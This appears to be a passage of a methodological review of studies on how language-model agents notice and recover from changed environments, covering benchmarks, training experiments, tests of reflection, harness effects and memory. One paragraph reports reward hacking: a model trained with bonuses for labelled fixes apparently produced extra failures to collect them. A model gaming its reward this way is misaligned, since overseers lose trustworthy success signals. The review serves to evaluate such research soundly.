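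### GPT-5.5 as solver, judge and contestant

GPT-5.5 helped to select the tasks, designed the changes, labelled the runs, and was then evaluated alongside the other models. The selection probably favours GPT-5.5, because every task in the test sets is one it had solved at least once both before and after the change, at the same reasoning effort and in the same harness as in the evaluation. A changed task that Kimi-2.6 could solve but GPT-5.5 could not would have been excluded. But the changes target assumptions from GPT-5.5's own runs, which could put it at a disadvantage. The net effect is unknown, though GPT-5.5 did not score higher than Kimi-2.6 on the changed tasks in ET-eval.

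The success rates come from scripts, so a lenient judge could not have raised them directly, but the stage labels are more open to bias. A model may more easily recognise a diagnosis phrased as it would phrase one itself. The judge also saw the grader's verdict on each run. Its instructions forbade using the verdict as evidence for a stage, but seeing that a run had passed could still have led it to label a vague remark as a diagnosis. Either bias could exaggerate the difference between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20, and the second could also exaggerate the link between diagnosis and success. Having people, or a model from another company, relabel a sample of runs without seeing the verdicts would show how large these effects are.

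### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways. The main method, GRPO, is reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from its better attempts. A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The table gives results on ET-eval, whose tasks were not used in training.

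| Training | Original | Changed | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points | 80% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 points | 80% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 points | 62% |
| GRPO, half ordinary tasks and half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 points | 51% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 points | 51% |

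Training on ordinary tasks with ECHO raised the success rates on both original and changed tasks but widened the absolute gap between them, as did training with GRPO. With GRPO, replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with changed ones more than doubled the success rate on unseen changed tasks and lowered it little or not at all on the original tasks. All the training sets contained 8,000 tasks, so extra data can't explain the gain. On changed TB-Lite tasks, which come from a different source, the success rate rose only from 2.7% to between 4.1% and 5.0%.

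ECHO reached 26.3% on changed tasks without training on any changed environments. Learning to predict the terminal's output may help a model spot output that doesn't fit, though ECHO also made the model much better at the original tasks. The experiments that trained on changed environments used only GRPO, so they do not show whether ECHO would add to the gain from that training.

The next experiment tried to teach the stages directly. Before each command, the model had to label the command's purpose as *execute*, *inspect*, *diagnose*, *revise* or *verify*. Requiring these labels only at test time raised the success rate on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels, while still rewarding only completed tasks, raised it to 37.9%.

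Giving the model extra reward for particular labelled steps added little. One scheme rewarded recovery after a labelled diagnosis or revision, and a final check of the work. The share of runs with a final check rose from 49.4% to 87.3%, but success on changed tasks only moved to 38.0%. Another scheme rewarded new fixes that followed a failure and a *diagnose* or *revise* label. The model then diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success rate fell to 25.1% and the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%.

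This second scheme's rewards may explain the extra failures. A completed task earned 1 point, each new fix earned another 0.1 for up to two fixes, and the model lost 0.05 if any command had failed. A run that failed once, made two labelled fixes and then passed could therefore earn 1.15 points, while a run that passed without any failures earned 1. Singh and colleagues had made sure that an unsuccessful run could not gain reward by creating failures, but a successful run still could. The reward also depended on the label and the pattern of commands, so a wrong diagnosis could earn as much as a right one. A third scheme added rewards for checking and finishing the task, and training with it reached 38.8%, less than one percentage point above training with labels alone.

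### A hidden rule that changes

In AGNI's tasks, the change often produces an error message or some other visible oddity, whereas in AdaExploreBench the only automatic sign is a fall in the agent's score. In one AdaExploreBench episode, the agent supervises production planning. For each case, it receives eight numbers, such as the labour hours remaining and the trend in a line's output, and chooses one of four actions, from keeping the current sequence to moving the order elsewhere. A hidden rule uses only three of the eight numbers to calculate how strong the intervention should be, and the agent scores highest by choosing the action closest to that strength.

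An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may probe the rule by inventing up to 16 cases and seeing the payoff of all four actions in each. It then answers the batch and sees the payoffs of its choices. The environment removes past cases and choices from the agent's context but leaves the payoffs and the probe results. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, another number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and one of the remaining two reverses its effect. The agent knows from the instructions that the rule may change, but not whether or when it will.

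Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 256 episodes. Calibrated accuracy gives partial credit for near-best choices and is 0% for random choice and 100% for always choosing the best action. To measure change recognition, they asked each agent just before the change, and again at the end, which numbers mattered and in which direction. They then compared the differences between the two reports with the true change, counting both missed and invented differences as errors.

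| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Distinct probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 | 0.1 |
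| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 | 0.2 |

Six of the models had learned enough before the change for their performance to drop measurably after it. Their calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. They partly recovered, but over the last two batches each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

Across six models, keeping the rule fixed for the whole episode raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 6.2 points. Only about half of the batches come after the rule change, so this amounts to roughly 12 points on those batches if the earlier scores stay the same. Leaving past cases and choices in view, which gave the agent evidence it did not have to collect, raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points. Including Qwen3.5-9B changes these averages to 5.3 and 10.3 points. The comparisons exclude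 Gemini-3.8-Flash.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points when the rule stayed fixed, while GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6. GPT-6 Sol also made far fewer probes in that condition, 57 instead of 99, which may have offset some of the benefit. Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points when past cases stayed in view. It cut its probes from 42 to 17 and almost stopped repeating old ones, so it had little chance to discover that the older cases had become misleading.

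Wang and colleagues conclude that agents reason well from good evidence but are poor at collecting it. The second claim has better support than the first. Across the seven models, extra evidence raised accuracy, but average change recognition fell from 22.6% to 20.7%, and the models' ability to name the relevant numbers hardly changed. Some agents may have looked for a similar past case and copied the action that had worked well, without understanding the rule any better.

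### Why more probing did not help

Models that probed more usually scored higher, with a correlation of 0.92 between the average number of distinct probes and calibrated accuracy. However, stronger models may be more thorough and also better at learning rules. Wang and colleagues tested whether probing more raises accuracy by requiring a minimum number of probes before every batch. Across seven models, the average number of distinct probes rose from 43 to 63 per episode, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-6 Luna lost 2.8 points after tripling its probes, and GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9 points after making 21 more probes.

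A probe is useful only if its result could distinguish between rules the agent hasn't ruled out. If the agent changes three numbers at once and the best action changes, it can't tell which number was responsible. It also learns little from changing a number whose effect it has already established. Repeating an old probe is especially informative after a suspected change, because any difference in the payoffs must come from a change in the rule. Among episodes by the same model, those with more repeated probes tended to have better change recognition. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more old probes than Gemini-3.8-Flash and recognised fewer changes.

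Choosing a good probe is also not enough, as one of GPT-6 Sol's production-planning episodes shows. The right response to a rising output trend was a weaker intervention before the change and a stronger one afterwards. GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in this trend. When the trend rose from −1 to +1, the payoff for the second-mildest action fell from 0.67 to 0.51, and the payoff for the next stronger action rose from −0.08 to 0.12. These results were evidence of the reversal, but the agent's final report still gave the old direction. In the first batch after the change, the agent chose the strongest action for a case with a steeply falling trend and earned −0.33, when the second-mildest action would have earned 0.5.

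Agents identified only 10.8% of such reversals, compared with 33.5% of the separate additions and removals that made up a replacement. But to get credit for a reversal, an agent must also have known the original direction. Before the change, agents had named exactly the right three numbers in only 23.8% of reports, and the best model did so in 46.1%. Agents therefore missed some changes because they had not learned the first rule.

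### Two bottlenecks

Singh and colleagues place the main difficulty after an agent notices an odd result, when it has to diagnose the cause and find a working fix. Wang and colleagues place it earlier, when the agent has to collect useful evidence and realise that old evidence is out of date. The environments explain part of this difference. A terminal agent that tries to save to a locked folder gets an error that points towards the cause, and one or two further commands can often confirm it. An agent in AdaExploreBench sees only lower payoffs, which could mean either that the rule has changed or that the agent never fully understood the old one. In 36.3% of episodes, the agent's final report was identical to the one it had given before the change.

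The studies also divide the process differently. AGNI's judge separates noticing a problem from identifying its cause. Change recognition combines them, so an agent that knows something is wrong but cannot name it scores no better than one that noticed nothing. AGNI's diagnosis stage covers both gathering evidence and interpreting it, which Wang and colleagues try to separate. Grok-4.20's fall from 80.0% recognition to 55.3% diagnosis may therefore be partly due to many commands that revealed nothing useful, a weakness Wang and colleagues also suspect in their agents. The studies had no model in common, so they cannot show whether a model that is weak at one step in a terminal is also weak at that step when learning a hidden rule.

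The results would be easier to compare if one group of agents learned only that something had changed and another also learned what. Singh and colleagues gave agents both pieces of information at once, and Wang and colleagues gave neither. If the warning alone closed most of the gap, the agents' main problem would be noticing the change. If agents improved only when they learned what had changed, their main problem would be diagnosis, and better change detection would help them little.

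## Whether reflection causes the recovery

Suppose the reporting agent finds its folder read-only and its first save fails. It then writes, "I assumed that last week's folder would still work, so I should check permissions first", and saves the report somewhere else. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The agent recovered.
2. It wrote a reflection before it recovered.
3. So the reflection caused the recovery.

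A trajectory can establish the first two statements, but the third does not follow from them, because it is about what would have happened if the same agent had met the same failure without reflecting. A tester could find out by stopping the run at the failed save, making 200 copies of it, and letting only half of them reflect. If 80 of the 100 copies that reflect recover, compared with 70 of the 100 that don't reflect, reflection raised the recovery rate by ten percentage points. Reading the 80 successful trajectories would not reveal how small this effect is, because each one contains a sensible reflection before the recovery.

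Five other explanations are possible, and each needs its own experiment.

| Rival explanation | In the example | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | The save failed at random and would have worked the second time | Allow equally many retries without reflection |
| More computation | Any extra reasoning would have helped as much | Give both versions the same number of tokens |
| The raw error message | "Permission denied" was enough | Keep the message and remove the reflection |
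| The harness | The software tried a backup folder by itself | Run the model in other harnesses, and the harness without a model |
| A choice already made | The agent was going to switch folders anyway | Swap the reflection for an irrelevant or false one before the agent acts |

### Retries and token budgets

An agent can recover from many failures just by retrying. If each new attempt has a 30% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, three retries recover 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of failed runs. If a reflection takes a third as many tokens as an attempt, three retries with reflections use as many tokens as four plain retries, which recover 76%. The reflecting agent therefore has to recover more than 76% of failed runs to show that reflection helps more than using the same tokens for plain retries.

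Shinn and colleagues controlled for retries by testing a version of their agent that restarted without reflecting, and it stopped improving sooner than the version that reflected. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports a less favourable result on an open-ended task. Across eight models, the pass rate rose by an average of 21.6 percentage points on the second attempt. Asking the models to explain their failure produced the largest average gain, but just telling them to retry worked about as well as two of the other reflection prompts. The models also repeated their original mistake more often than expected by chance. Much of the 21.6-point gain may therefore come from having a second attempt.

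A second pass can also make answers worse. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares people and language models that review their own answers on three tasks. People improved on all three, by 17.8%, 6.0% and 4.7% on average, while no model improved consistently. On the most subjective task, which involved film ratings, every model got worse, by 5.1% to 29.2%.

The changes in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) are larger still. Devstral-2-123B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 40.0% after revision, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 56.1% to 83.7%. Three other models had the same initial accuracy, 84.77%, which may mean that each gave one common answer to nearly every question. If so, Qwen3-Coder-30B could have gained most of its 28 points by giving that answer more often. In both studies the models reviewed their answers without new evidence, whereas a tool failure gives an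 agent new evidence. The results still show that a second pass can substantially raise or lower a score without any change in the environment.

An instruction to reflect may also produce no real reflection. In a pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model had to fill in a checklist as they worked, with entries on consistency, assumptions and direction. On two of the six types of task, all of Qwen's entries were boilerplate. Llama wrote no proper entries in 85% of its runs. Reflection changed Qwen's approach in only one of its 60 runs, where it replaced one wrong answer with another, and it never changed Llama's. The checklist also lengthened the output by 30% to 60%, and a quarter of Llama's runs hit the length limit before they finished. An agent can therefore do worse with reflection because it reaches the length limit, even if the reflections themselves do no harm.

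*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) provides better evidence for reflection. Its system chooses a machine-learning method and its settings by repeated trials. Removing the reflection module worsened the system's average rank over ten datasets from 1.1 to 1.7, and the gap widened late in the search, when there was more history to learn from. If the ranking covered only these two versions and gave both first place in a tie, the averages imply seven wins for reflection, two ties and one loss. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The comparison also controls for the number of trials but not the number of tokens.

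### False lessons in memory

If reflection causes recovery, the content of the reflection should matter. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for false lessons in the public logs of the *Reflexion* experiments on household tasks, which used the old model gpt-3.5-turbo. For each task they calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate, the share of reflections after the first that were at least 85% similar to an earlier one. Of the 50 tasks on which the agent had reflected, 16 had a rate of 0.5 or more. They call these tasks "frozen" because the agent's memory had stopped changing, even though it restarted with the correct task each time.

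None of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen environments named the object the task was about. In one environment, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, meaning the agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory now took one each, which suggests that the stored lessons had been hindering the agent. The agent still failed the other 14 after ten attempts, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that these were too hard for the model with or without memory.

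The paper's figures for the original runs make that conclusion doubtful. According to the paper, none of the 16 runs succeeded within ten attempts, yet they took an average of 7.6 attempts to succeed. The 16 numbers behind this average range from 2 to 14 and add up to 121, the total number of reflections, which suggests that they count the reflections in each run. The agent wrote one reflection after each failure and had 15 attempts, so a run with only two reflections presumably succeeded on its third attempt. On that reading, 12 of the 16 runs succeeded within ten attempts with memory, compared with two without it. Memory would then have helped far more often than it hurt, unless the rerun differed from the original in some other way.

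It would be surprising if lessons about the wrong object helped. The agent may have ignored them, in which case they did not cause its recoveries. The analysis may also have paired some logs with the wrong task names, which would also explain a count of exactly zero. Checking each reflection against the task description in its own log would show whether this happened.

The strong correlation between repetition and the number of attempts (0.81) also results partly from how repetition is measured. A run with 14 reflections has many chances to repeat an earlier one, which is impossible in a run that succeeds after a single reflection.

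Dixit and colleagues also tried to correct the lessons by having a program list the failed actions and the task in the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. Without this help, a newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two tasks. Knowing the task was evidently not enough to complete it. The experiment also does not show whether the list of failed actions would have been as useful as the reflections, because no version of the agent saw the list without writing a reflection about it.

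*BenchTrace* (2026) measures the content of reflection in more detail, scoring whether an agent detects a past failure, locates the step that caused it and diagnoses why it happened. Agents that did all three correctly were more likely to avoid the same failure afterwards. Agents that found the right step but not the reason were less likely to avoid it than other agents. This fits the idea that a partly correct lesson can mislead, but the evidence is correlational, like the link Singh and colleagues found between diagnosis and success.

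### Swapping what the agent has recorded

To establish a causal link, a tester can change the recorded text and see whether the action changes. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) did this with short decision problems. The model had to choose one of six actions, including option A, option B, vetoing the plan and deferring the decision. One field in its record, such as a reason, a memory or a prohibition, determined the right action. Jia fixed the right action before the model responded and hid it from the model.

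In one experiment, gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max each faced 120 events under several conditions.

| What the model saw | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| The full record | 100% |
| Only the decisive field | 100% |
| Only information about which actions are usual | at most 21% |
| Only the surface context | 3% |
| The decisive field from a different event | 1% to 2% |

When given a field from the wrong event, gpt-5.4-mini took the action that the field indicated in 95.8% of cases, and qwen3-max did so in 53.3%. A false or misplaced record can therefore control what a model does. Jia reduced both rates to 3.3% with a small program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event and deferred the decision if it did not. A similar check might detect when a lesson about a tomato appears in a task about a mug.

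Extra text does not explain these results. In a small run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jia kept the number of tokens in the prompts and outputs the same across conditions. The model still chose correctly 90.0% of the time with the structured record, compared with 32.5% when it had only information about the usual actions.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the decisive field contained a code for the right action, so the models were largely following an instruction. A real reflection, such as "check permissions before choosing a folder", leaves the agent to work out what to do. Jia also tested whether the strength of the link between record and action helps to predict success in software work. Six models had to find the file responsible for each of 300 reported faults. Adding the measure to a set of ordinary predictors raised the AUC, the chance that a random success is ranked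 above a random failure, from 0.873 to 0.935. This shows that the measure improves prediction, but not that the recorded state caused the successes.

Jia notes that "causal" here refers to changes the experimenter makes to the prompt, not to the model's inner workings. A model might therefore follow a lesson that someone else inserts, yet write its own lessons after it has, in effect, made its choice, describing what it was about to do anyway. To check for this, the tester can stop the reporting agent just after the error and make some copies choose a folder immediately, without writing anything. If 90 of 100 copies already choose a new folder, reflection can add at most ten more recoveries.

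### Planning, rules and the language model

An agent that reflects usually has other components that could deserve the credit. An experiment with a cooperative version of Battleship, in which the agent fires at hidden ships and asks questions whose answers may be wrong, added these components one at a time:

1. Belief tracking estimates where the ships are.
2. Planning simulates possible moves and compares them.
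3. Rule-based reflection revises the agent's settings, without a language model, if three conditions hold: its confidence has been low for at least two turns, it has not made a revision recently, and a simulation predicts that the revision will help.
4. Model-written revision lets a small language model propose changes at such moments.

Each version played 54 games.

| Version | Games won | Win rate |
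|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 27 | 50.0% |
| With planning | 40 | 74.1% |
| With the reflection layer installed but revision off | 31 | 57.4% |
| With rule-based revision on | 30 | 55.6% |
| With model-written revision | 29 | 53.7% |

Planning made by far the largest positive difference, without any calls to a language model. Adding the reflection layer also led the agent to ask about eight questions per game instead of 12, so the drop from 40 wins to 31 doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. The last three versions differ by only one win each, so the experiment detected no effect of revision on winning. The agent called the language model on only 4.3% of turns, which gave the model few chances to make a difference, though it improved the accuracy of the agent's shots very slightly.

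An average near zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out. On one board, the agent won after three rule-based revisions, but with revision off it used all 40 shots and lost. On three other boards, revisions responded to a brief loss of confidence and moved shots away from the right area. The researchers concluded that rule-based reflection works but triggers at the wrong times. They may be right, but the claim rests on 12 boards taken from lists of the best and worst results, so large effects in both directions were likely to appear even by chance. Replaying the same boards many times with revision on and off would show which effects persist.

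*ReForge* (2026) tests different ways of revising a program that chooses the quality of streamed video, while keeping the rest of the revision process the same. One method uses a language model to revise the program in stages. Another uses an evolutionary search, which varies programs and keeps the better ones. Both started from the same program, and their revisions went through the same checks. After four stages, the language model's programs scored 1.794 on average and the search's scored 1.771. The advantage was small but consistent, as the worst of the three language-model runs beat the best run of every alternative. The search tried up to 64 programs per round on every set of conditions, whereas the language model tried none. The language model probably helped by finding good revisions with less trial and error, since an ordinary search could reach almost the same score.

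### The contingency-shock test

At first sight, *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* offers much stronger evidence. In its contingency-shock test, all 150 reflective agents abandoned a favoured state after its payoff reversed. But the test did not involve a language model. "Reflection" was a number *r*, which measured how well the agent's current state suited its experience. After each step, the agent updated its preference *V* for that state:

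new *V* = old *V* + 0.05 · tanh(2*r*)

The tanh function keeps each change below 0.05 in size. A higher preference makes the agent more likely to enter the state. The control agents calculated the same *r* but never updated *V*.

At step 300 the experimenters replaced *r* with −|*r*| whenever an agent was in its favoured state. Each visit could then only lower the preference for that state, while other states could still gain. The agents were therefore almost certain to switch eventually, and the median of 152 steps mostly reflects how strong their preferences had become and how small each update was. The agents also had nothing to diagnose, because the experimenters reversed the reflection signal directly. For the reporting agent, this would be like inserting "stop using this folder" into its memory after every save.

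The comparison with the controls does not show that reflection is better than other kinds of learning, since the update is a simple form of reinforcement learning. A more informative control would apply updates of the same size in random directions, to test whether the content of the signal matters. Another would have agents learn from the payoff without any step labelled reflection, though in this design that might be identical to reflection. The paper varies the size of the updates and finds that larger ones make the agents' dispositions diverge more, up to a limit, but that experiment measured divergence between agents rather than recovery from the shock.

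The control agents' share of time in the shocked state fell from 40% to 25%, the share expected if they used all four states equally, although nothing about them had changed. This was probably a selection effect. The experimenters chose each agent's most-visited state, which for a control agent was popular partly by luck, and its share then returned to normal. Even a large change in behaviour right after a shock can therefore have nothing to do with the shock, let alone with reflection.

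### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has two well-known scores on the benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, shows that the scores come from different harnesses and different settings for how much the model reasons.

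| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, had already pointed to the importance of these features in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness had discarded that model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages when the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own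 tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

The model's weights and the games were the same in both columns. In both harnesses, the model had to work out the rules for itself. The Provider Adapter made it easier to build on that work, so the system that adapted was the model and harness together. More computation can't explain the improvement, because the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total where both harnesses solved a game at the same level of effort.

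This is close to an experiment that removes reflections, because the Standard harness discards most of the model's earlier reasoning and the score falls. But it also discards maps, plans and half-tested guesses, and it handles long histories differently. The comparison shows that continuity of reasoning matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate reflection. To do that, a tester would have to keep the other material, handle long histories the same way, and delete only the passages in which the model assesses its earlier decisions. The games are also unfamiliar to the model but don't silently change, so the scores measure learning in new conditions more than recovery from a broken strategy.

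Mixing harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

A harness can also handle the recovery itself. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which agents download trade records from an unreliable server. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script without any language model scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records as many points as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues then left decisions about retries, duplicates and submission to the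 models, and compared the submissions with the true records. Eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

They credit a score to the model only if the decisions that the test claims to measure are among those that the harness leaves to the model (D_claimed ⊆ D_model). The model's choices must also vary. In an intermediate version, the models could decide only whether to retry or skip a failed request, and they never chose to skip in 120 runs, so nobody could estimate the effect of that choice. Similarly, if an agent writes much the same reflection after every failure, the tester cannot tell from its ordinary runs what difference the reflection makes, and has to create the variation by removing or replacing it.

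Even if a reflection did cause the recovery, the decision to reflect may have been the programmer's. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) call a learning process extrinsic if a fixed mechanism controls how the agent learns, and intrinsic if the agent controls this itself. In *Reflexion*, the agent writes the lesson, but the harness makes it write one after each failure. Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed loops are likely to fail under shift because they assume a particular kind of task or feedback. Their examples are suggestive, but they acknowledge that the claim still needs systematic testing. One test would compare an agent that reflects on a fixed schedule with one that chooses when to reflect, before and after a change in the kind of feedback.

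### Rewarding what the agent would have done

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) define environments in which an agent's reward can depend on what it would have done in other circumstances. An ordinary environment is a function μ(*h*) that takes the interaction history *h* and returns the next observation and reward. An extended environment, μ(π, *h*), also takes the agent π as an input, so it can run a copy of the agent on a different history and base the real agent's reward on what the copy does.

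In one example, the environment compares the agent's action with what a copy of it would have done if all past rewards had been zero. The agent gets +1 if the two actions match and −1 if they differ. It therefore earns rewards for ignoring rewards, which is close to a paradox if the agent ignores them only because doing so earns rewards.

In another, Tempting Button, a button appears on a quarter of turns. With a button present, pressing it earns +1 and leaving it alone earns −1. On the other turns the agent's action doesn't matter. The environment asks a copy what it would have done if there had been a button, and gives the real agent −1 if the copy would have pressed it and +1 otherwise. If the agent and its copies press with probability *p*, the average reward per turn is

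0.25(2*p* − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2*p*) = 0.5 − *p*.

An agent does best by never pressing, even though each individual press increases its reward. Alexander and colleagues tested four standard learning agents for 100,000 steps. Their average rewards ranged from −0.24 to −0.50, which corresponds to pressing between 74% and nearly 100% of the time. An agent that decided by coin toss would have averaged zero.

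A high score in one such environment is not evidence of self-reflection. An agent that repeats any single action other than pressing the button earns the full +0.5 in Tempting Button. It also gets +1 on every turn of the first example, because its past rewards never affect what it does. Alexander and colleagues therefore average scores over 25 environments. In one, the agent has to judge whether statements about its own behaviour are true, and giving the same answer every time does not work.

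The method also requires that identically trained copies behave identically. Language-model agents often choose their words partly at random, so copies may act differently by chance. If the copies share a disk, files written by one could also affect the other. Giving each copy the same list of random numbers and a separate disk would reduce these problems.

A shift test changes the environment, and its rewards don't depend on the agent's hypothetical choices. An extended environment keeps the same rule throughout, but the reward for a visible action can change as learning changes the agent's hypothetical choices. Wibowo and colleagues' definition doesn't count this as a shift, because the change comes from the agent's policy. The two kinds of test also measure different abilities. The reporting agent could recover from a locked folder by trying others until one worked, without knowing how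 it would act in other circumstances. An agent that predicted its own choices perfectly could still fail to notice that the folder was locked.

Copying the agent is still useful in a shift test. When the reporting agent's save fails, the harness can start a copy from the same point with the reflection step removed, and record what each does next. One pair proves little if the agents choose partly at random. Over many pairs, the difference in recovery rate between the originals and the copies estimates how much reflection contributed, as long as both get the same error message, number of retries and token budget.

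## Keeping and discarding lessons across repeated changes

A lesson that helps an agent recover from one change can mislead it after the next. The lesson "send reports by e-mail" helps when the reporting agent's folder becomes read-only, but not if the administrator later unlocks the folder and the mail server starts rejecting attachments. An agent will sometimes act on outdated lessons if it keeps them all, but will forget some that still hold if it discards them quickly. Researchers call this the conflict between stability (keeping what is still valid) and plasticity (learning what is new).

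*Always-On Agents* (2026) traces the problem of forgetting old lessons to a 1989 finding that training a neural network on a new task overwrites the weights that solved the old one. An agent with fixed weights can't forget in this way, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that external memory only moves the problem elsewhere. An agent that freely saves new records learns quickly, but its memory fills with duplicates and contradictions, and an outdated record can lead the model to ignore a correct update.

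### Why one change is not enough

Suppose that under conditions A only the folder works, and under conditions B only e-mail works. The reporting agent files 20 reports under A, 20 under B, and 20 more under A. Finding a method it doesn't remember costs it five failed reports. Three agents with different memories start with the folder:

- The hoarder keeps every method that has ever worked and picks among them at random. It searches only if it remembers no alternative.
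- The overwriter deletes a method as soon as it fails.
- The labeller keeps a failed method with a note that it has stopped working, and tries it again if its current method fails.

| Reports lost | After the change from A to B | After the return to A |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarder (on average) | 13 | 10 |
| Overwriter | 6 | 6 |
| Labeller | 6 | 1 |

A test that stopped after the first change away from A would give the same score to an agent that overwrites its old lessons and an agent that keeps them, labelled with the conditions they apply to. The test has to return to A to show that the first agent has discarded useful lessons.

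The return is informative only if the agent had switched to B. In Ye's set-shifting test, mimo-v2.5 looked good when the first group of tools came back, mainly because it had never settled on the second. In a test that only alternates between two conditions, like Zeng and Wang's, an agent can also take a shortcut by following the rule "if one fails, use the other". Mixing returns with conditions the agent has never met, as Ye did, makes that rule less useful.

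### Old records and rewritten ones

An agent that keeps more old records may lose plasticity and gain little stability in return, according to *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's travel-planning cases, an agent shows plasticity if it adopts a lasting update and stability if it keeps an established preference when the newer information is only temporary. The researchers held the question and the right answer fixed while adding other memories. Harmless additions had little effect, but repeated old history, or memories with a conflicting value for the same item, made the agent much less likely to adopt valid updates and barely improved stability. Sometimes the old records displaced the update from the three memories that the agent retrieved. At other times the agent retrieved the update but did not follow it.

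Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that revising the memory carries its own risk. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution in view. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100% to about 53%. When it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the repeated rewriting probably caused the drop.

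Newer models had a milder version of the problem. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each managed their own memory for 400 steps. All four improved at first and then fell 10 to 22 points from their peaks, although Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory (48% against 40%).

The puzzles never changed in these experiments, so an agent that loses a valid lesson after a shift might have lost it anyway. A tester therefore needs a no-shift control for the agent's memory as well as its performance.

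### Revising only what changed

In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) score what agents have saved as well as what they do. Their benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 18 simulated applications, including a cinema's booking system, a hospital's appointment book and a file system. For each application, they chose facts that an agent can discover with its tools and wrote tasks that depend on those facts. Some facts are structural, such as which folder receives a delivery, and others are rules, such as which checkout channels a pricing policy accepts.

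Just before certain tasks, some facts become false without notice while others stay true. In the file system, for example, new folders replace some of the delivery folders, but the delivery policy stays the same. Limits on tool use make it impractical to rediscover everything each time. The benchmark has 352 tasks and 26 such changes, one to three per application.

Twenty models worked through each series of tasks twice in the Hermes harness, once with their memory kept between tasks and once with it erased. Scripts graded the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra compared the agents' notes with a private list of currently true facts. The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the models.

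| Model | Memory erased | Memory kept | First task after a change, memory kept | Changed facts recorded after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
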